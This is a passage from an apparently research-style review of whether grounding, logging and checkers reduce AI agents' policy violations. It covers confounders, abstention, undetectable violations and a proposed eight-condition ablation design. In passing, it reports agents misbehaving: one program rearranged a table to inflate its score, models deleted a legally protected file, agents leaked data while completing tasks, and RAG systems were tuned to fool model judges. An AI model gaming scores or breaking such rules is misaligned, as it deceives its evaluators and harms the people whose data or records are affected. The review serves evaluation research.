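| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 |

ScientistOne did best on all three measures, but the other systems show no consistent link between them. Sakana's system invented no references and broke the most rules, though Meng and colleagues attribute most of those violations to a poor fit between its design and the tasks. DeepScientist invented a fifth of its references and has no recorded violations. (Two of the five judging runs did flag one of its programs for rearranging a table to inflate its score, but that fell short of a majority.)

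The most verifiable system, ScientistOne, didn't always produce the best solutions. It ranked first on two of the five problems, tied for first on another, and came fourth on a scheduling problem. Meng and colleagues built both ScientistOne and the audit, and five systems are too few to establish a general relationship.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) had more data, but it measured how closely models followed a required procedure. Seven models did 12 types of task, and a program scored how well each model kept to the procedure. Across the 84 combinations of model and task type, the correlation between following the procedure and getting the right answer was 0.60. All the agents left the same kind of record, so differences in verifiability can't explain that correlation. Some models are better at both, and some types of task make both harder.

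### How a third factor creates a difference

Suppose someone compared 200 systems and found that the grounded ones broke fewer rules. Suppose also that half the systems use a strong model and half a weak one, and that strong-model systems break rules 5% of the time and weak-model systems 25%, whether or not they are grounded.

| | Grounded systems | Ungrounded systems | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
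| 100 strong-model systems | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 weak-model systems | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Average violation rate | 9% | 21% | |

The average rule-breaking rate is (80 × 5% + 20 × 25%) / 100 = 9% for grounded systems and (20 × 5% + 80 × 25%) / 100 = 21% for ungrounded ones. Grounding seems to cut rule-breaking by more than half, although it has no effect. The gap arises only because developers with strong models were more likely to add grounding.

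The gap disappears when strong systems are compared only with strong ones and weak with weak, provided the researcher knows which are which. If a fifth of the systems in every cell of the table are mislabelled, the grounded systems labelled "strong" break rules 6.2% of the time and the ungrounded ones 15%. Among those labelled "weak", the rates are 15% and 23.8%. Nearly nine of the original 12 points remain, so adjusting for a rough measure of strength isn't enough to remove the gap.

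Model strength is a likely confounder. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability report that the newest frontier models have much lower violation rates overall.

Spending on safety could also explain the better behaviour. A company that pays for citations and logs may also pay for safety training and for people to attack the system before release, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. Respecting rules can also make a product look less well sourced. Stanford HAI points out that developers who follow the BBC's restrictions on crawlers will have fewer BBC links to show.

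Narrow tasks are often easier both to do and to check. An agent that only reports delivery dates has few chances to break a rule, and anyone can compare its answers with the order database. According to notes on a talk in Straive Talks (2026), human experts check the output of 74% of agents, and 80% of deployed agents have fixed workflows, meaning that an engineer has already decided where the agent gets its data. If these agents make few mistakes, the reason may be the simplicity of their work rather than the checking.

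A similar problem affects comparisons of coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex differ in how well they follow written project instructions, but it can't rule out that the agents faced different kinds of instruction, project or programming language.

A system's behaviour can also affect how verifiable it is. A company may add logs and checks because its system has misbehaved, in which case the most heavily checked systems would include some of the worst behaved.

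### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A system can look more reliable because it answers less often. Suppose that two systems receive the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded system | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Grounded system | 54 | 6 | 40 | 10% |

The grounded system's error rate is a third of the ungrounded system's, but it gives users 16 fewer right answers. Abstention alone could explain the whole improvement, with no gain in knowledge. If the grounded system had answered the 40 questions it declined and got 16 of them right, it would have matched the ungrounded system exactly, with 70 right and 30 wrong.

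Which system is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0, the ungrounded system scores 70 − 30c and the grounded one 54 − 6c. The grounded system therefore scores higher whenever c is above 2/3, as it surely is for a court filing, but not in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, where c is zero.

Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. A program counted an answer as grounded if every file and name in it appeared in files the model had opened. When the prompt told the models to use only what they had read or to reply that they didn't know, Gemma-4-31B's share of grounded answers rose by 11.6 percentage points, although it opened hardly any more files. But 71% of its grounded answers were refusals, which passed because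 they contained no names to check.

For the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, refusals made up 92% of the grounded answers. With the prompt, that model also opened about seven more files per question, and its rate of correct answers rose by 10 points, so the prompt did more than make it cautious. Neither effect could be seen from the rise in grounded answers alone.

Abstention can also lower the number of rule violations. Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute, warns that an agent that fails at its task may look safe because it never got far enough to leak anything.

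### Violations that leave no trace

Verifiable systems usually keep better records, which let auditors find a larger share of violations. Suppose that an agent with full logs breaks rules in 6% of its tasks and an agent with partial logs in 12%. If auditors find 90% of the first agent's violations but only 40% of the second's, they will report rates of 5.4% and 4.8%, and the agent that breaks rules half as often will look slightly worse.

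Some violations are impossible to find. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable. If a rule requires a person's approval before an agent sends an email, and the log has no field for approvals, auditors cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many emails it records. If they count such cases as compliant, poor logging will make the agent appear better behaved.

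*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tested how missing evidence affects models' judgements of completed agent runs. The models judged the runs with about 25% or 75% of the evidence hidden from a selected part of each record. The judgements failed more often when more evidence was missing, for both models and on both test sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set, the failure rate rose from 24.3% to 31.4%. The agents' behaviour was identical each time, so the missing evidence caused the increase.

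### Scoring a system with its own checker

A system that releases only what its checker accepts will get a perfect score from that checker, even if some of the released outputs are wrong. An evaluation has to use a different test, or it will count those errors as successes.

Even a test that only resembles a system's own checks can inflate its score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a search system that used a language model to judge which documents were relevant. The system scored 0.81 when a model evaluated its results and 0.63 when people did. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the problem on purpose by tuning a RAG system to score well with a model judge. It achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt, had leaked or were predictable.

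Formal verification has the same weakness if the evaluation reuses a faulty specification. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) describes programs that a proof checker certified because their specifications were missing a requirement. One program met its specification but answered NO for an input where the right answer was YES, and the task's official tests exposed the error.

ScientistOne is a less clear case. Before it finishes a paper, it compares each claim with its source, and the audit checks for much the same things. However, the auditors reran the code, looked up references in academic databases and had people confirm the failures, so the audit didn't just repeat the system's own check. The other four systems were still at a disadvantage because nobody had designed them with this audit in mind.

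Using one model as both writer and judge may do less harm than using the same test twice. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three models judged the same RAG answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. Among the answers without that claim, the model that wrote an answer flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two did. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between its labels and the judges' broader task, not to leniency.

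### Two outcomes in one score

A single success rate, like τ²-bench's, counts broken rules and unfinished work alike as failures. A single score can also hide a difference between an agent's correctness and its safety. *It Did the Job Perfectly and Leaked Anyway*, by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes a test by two government safety institutes. In one delivery scenario, two models completed the task correctly but handled the data unsafely in every run. Averaging each model's correctness and safety scores would give 50%, the same as for an agent that scored 50% on both.

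How researchers combine the outcomes can determine whether a safeguard seems to work. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a program that blocks actions forbidden by a written policy. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, ordinary success fell. When the researchers counted only successes that broke no rule, the same runs showed a significant gain, but only if they took the policy to require a separate confirmation for each action. The gain disappeared if one confirmation could cover several actions.

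Stricter scoring can also change which model looks best. When Cao and colleagues disqualified successes that contained a procedural fault, the ranking of their three models changed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models, so this ranking needs an independent check.

### What ablations can settle

Ablations are the best reply to these objections because they compare a system with and without a component. The model, the developer's budget and the task stay the same, so none of them can explain a difference. Experiments that give every model the same documents also remove differences in search quality. The other problems need their own precautions, such as reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately, keeping the same logs in every condition and using an independent grader.

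Many such experiments measure correctness or whether sources support an answer, and several measure compliance with content rules. For organisations' own policies, a few isolate the effect of the rule text or a checker, but hardly any isolate the effect of retrieval. Shi and colleagues varied retrieval at their simulated bank, but their success score didn't separate broken rules from unfinished work. No such experiment seems to exist for conduct rules, such as not pretending to be human. Sparrow's developers measured violations of these rules but didn't have people attack the trained system with search switched off.

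The best evidence that grounding in facts can reduce policy violations comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They gave 13 fairly small models queues of ten requests, such as requests to delete old files. One file was off limits, for instance because a legal hold required the company to keep it. Each queue had two versions that differed only in one earlier item, which was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted.

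Every model was more likely to delete the protected file when it came after the file with the lifted hold, though for two models the increase could be due to chance. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. A program, not a model judge, detected the violations from the agents' actions. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and worked better than repeating the rule where the two remedies were compared. But the status label stated the conclusion the models were supposed to reach, whereas they would often have to work it out from a record retrieved from a real database.

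An ablation can still mislead if it measures only one outcome. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text from PolicyGuard's checker and left only the checklist, the checker still caught every forbidden request, but GPT-5.4's success rate on permitted tasks fell from 44% to 29%. Measuring only refusals would have made the policy text look useless.

A finding of no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the system may hide the benefit. Alzahrani (2026) gives an example in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, from a simulated investment program with no language model. Perfect information about the state of the market didn't measurably improve the program's results, but the component that received it preserved only 29% of the difference between good and bad markets. Similarly, retrieving the right rule can't help if the model doesn't use it.

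Results can also go out of date. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into formal access rules. Removing retrieval lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on one set of documents and 62 on another when the system used an older version of DeepSeek's model. The effects were much smaller with a newer version.

Testing one component at a time can also miss the effect of components that work only together. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each company policy into a flowchart and had a second model track the agent's progress through it. They tested GPT-5.4 on 19 telecom tasks that required action.

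| | Ordinary policy text | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|
| No separate tracker | 1 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Separate tracker | 1 of 19 | 13 of 19 |

The numbers show how many tasks the agent completed in all four trials. Neither the flow chart nor the tracker helped by itself, but together they helped a great deal.

### An experiment with eight conditions

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. Switching retrieval, rule text and a checker each on or off gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The experiment could simulate a service desk where every agent runs on the same model and has the same tools for viewing and changing accounts.

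| Factor | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (R) | Search returns relevant product documents, but never the policy | Search returns equally long documents on other subjects |
| Rule text (T) | The prompt contains the company's policy | The prompt contains an equally long company text without rules |
| Checker (C) | The checker can block an action before it happens | The checker records its verdict but blocks nothing |

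The policy has to stay out of the searchable documents, or switching on retrieval would also give the model the rules. The checker needs its own copy of the policy and its own access to customer records, so that it works equally well in every condition where it is on.

The substitute texts rule out prompt length as the cause of a difference. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) used this method on τ²-bench. Agents given a written plan for the task succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents given the same number of shuffled words from the policy (90% interval, 1.2 to 13.4 points). Shuffled words are hard to read as well as unhelpful, so a readable but unhelpful text would be a better substitute.

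The checker must run during the conversation, because a finished record can't show what an agent would have done after a block. This is true even though Wu and Gong found that Sentinel made the same decisions on finished records as it would have made before each action. All eight conditions also need the same logging, which should add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action and keeping a tamper-evident record.

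Half of the outcomes concern permitted requests, which an agent can complete correctly, complete wrongly or decline. The others concern forbidden requests. For these, the researchers should count attempted and completed violations separately, because rule text can reduce attempts, while a checker may stop an action without making the agent less likely to try it. A program that shares no code or prompts with the checker would compare the final records with the known correct result. People who don't know which condition the agent was in would judge what it told the customer.

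For each outcome, the researchers could then fit

rate = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃C + b₁₂RT + b₁₃RC + b₂₃TC + b₁₂₃RTC

where each factor equals +½ when it is on and −½ when it is off. The coefficient b₁ is the average effect of retrieval across the other conditions. The coefficient b₁₂ shows how much that effect changes when the agent also has the rule text, which matters if an agent needs both the rule and the facts to comply.

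#### How many tasks it would need

Suppose that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 20% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs needed with a factor on, and again with it off, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

 = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 902

That makes 1,804 runs, or 226 in each of the eight conditions after rounding up. Three separate experiments would need three times as many, because in this design every run contributes to the estimates for all three factors. Detecting a rise in correct completions from 60% to 65% takes more runs, 367 per condition, because rates nearer 50% vary more by chance. With 226 forbidden and 367 permitted requests, each used once in every condition, the experiment would have 593 tasks and 4,744 runs.

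The calculation treats runs as independent. Using the same tasks in every condition usually makes the comparison more precise, but running a few tasks many times can't replace a varied set. Detecting an interaction of five points would take four times as many runs, about 7,200 for violations alone, because an interaction is the difference between two differences, each estimated from half the data. Alzahrani ran a factorial experiment with three factors but only six repetitions, and couldn't tell whether the factors interacted. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) used 60 simulated household tasks per condition, each run once, which were too few to distinguish any of the methods.

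Computing costs shouldn't be the main obstacle. Zhang, Xu and Chen's retail runs averaged 1.4 to 7.4 cents each, depending on the configuration. At those prices, 4,744 runs would cost about $65 to $350, though frontier models would cost more. Writing 593 tasks and grading them correctly would be harder. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and found that the graders for 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. So the researchers would have to test their grader on known right and wrong outcomes before running any of the eight conditions.
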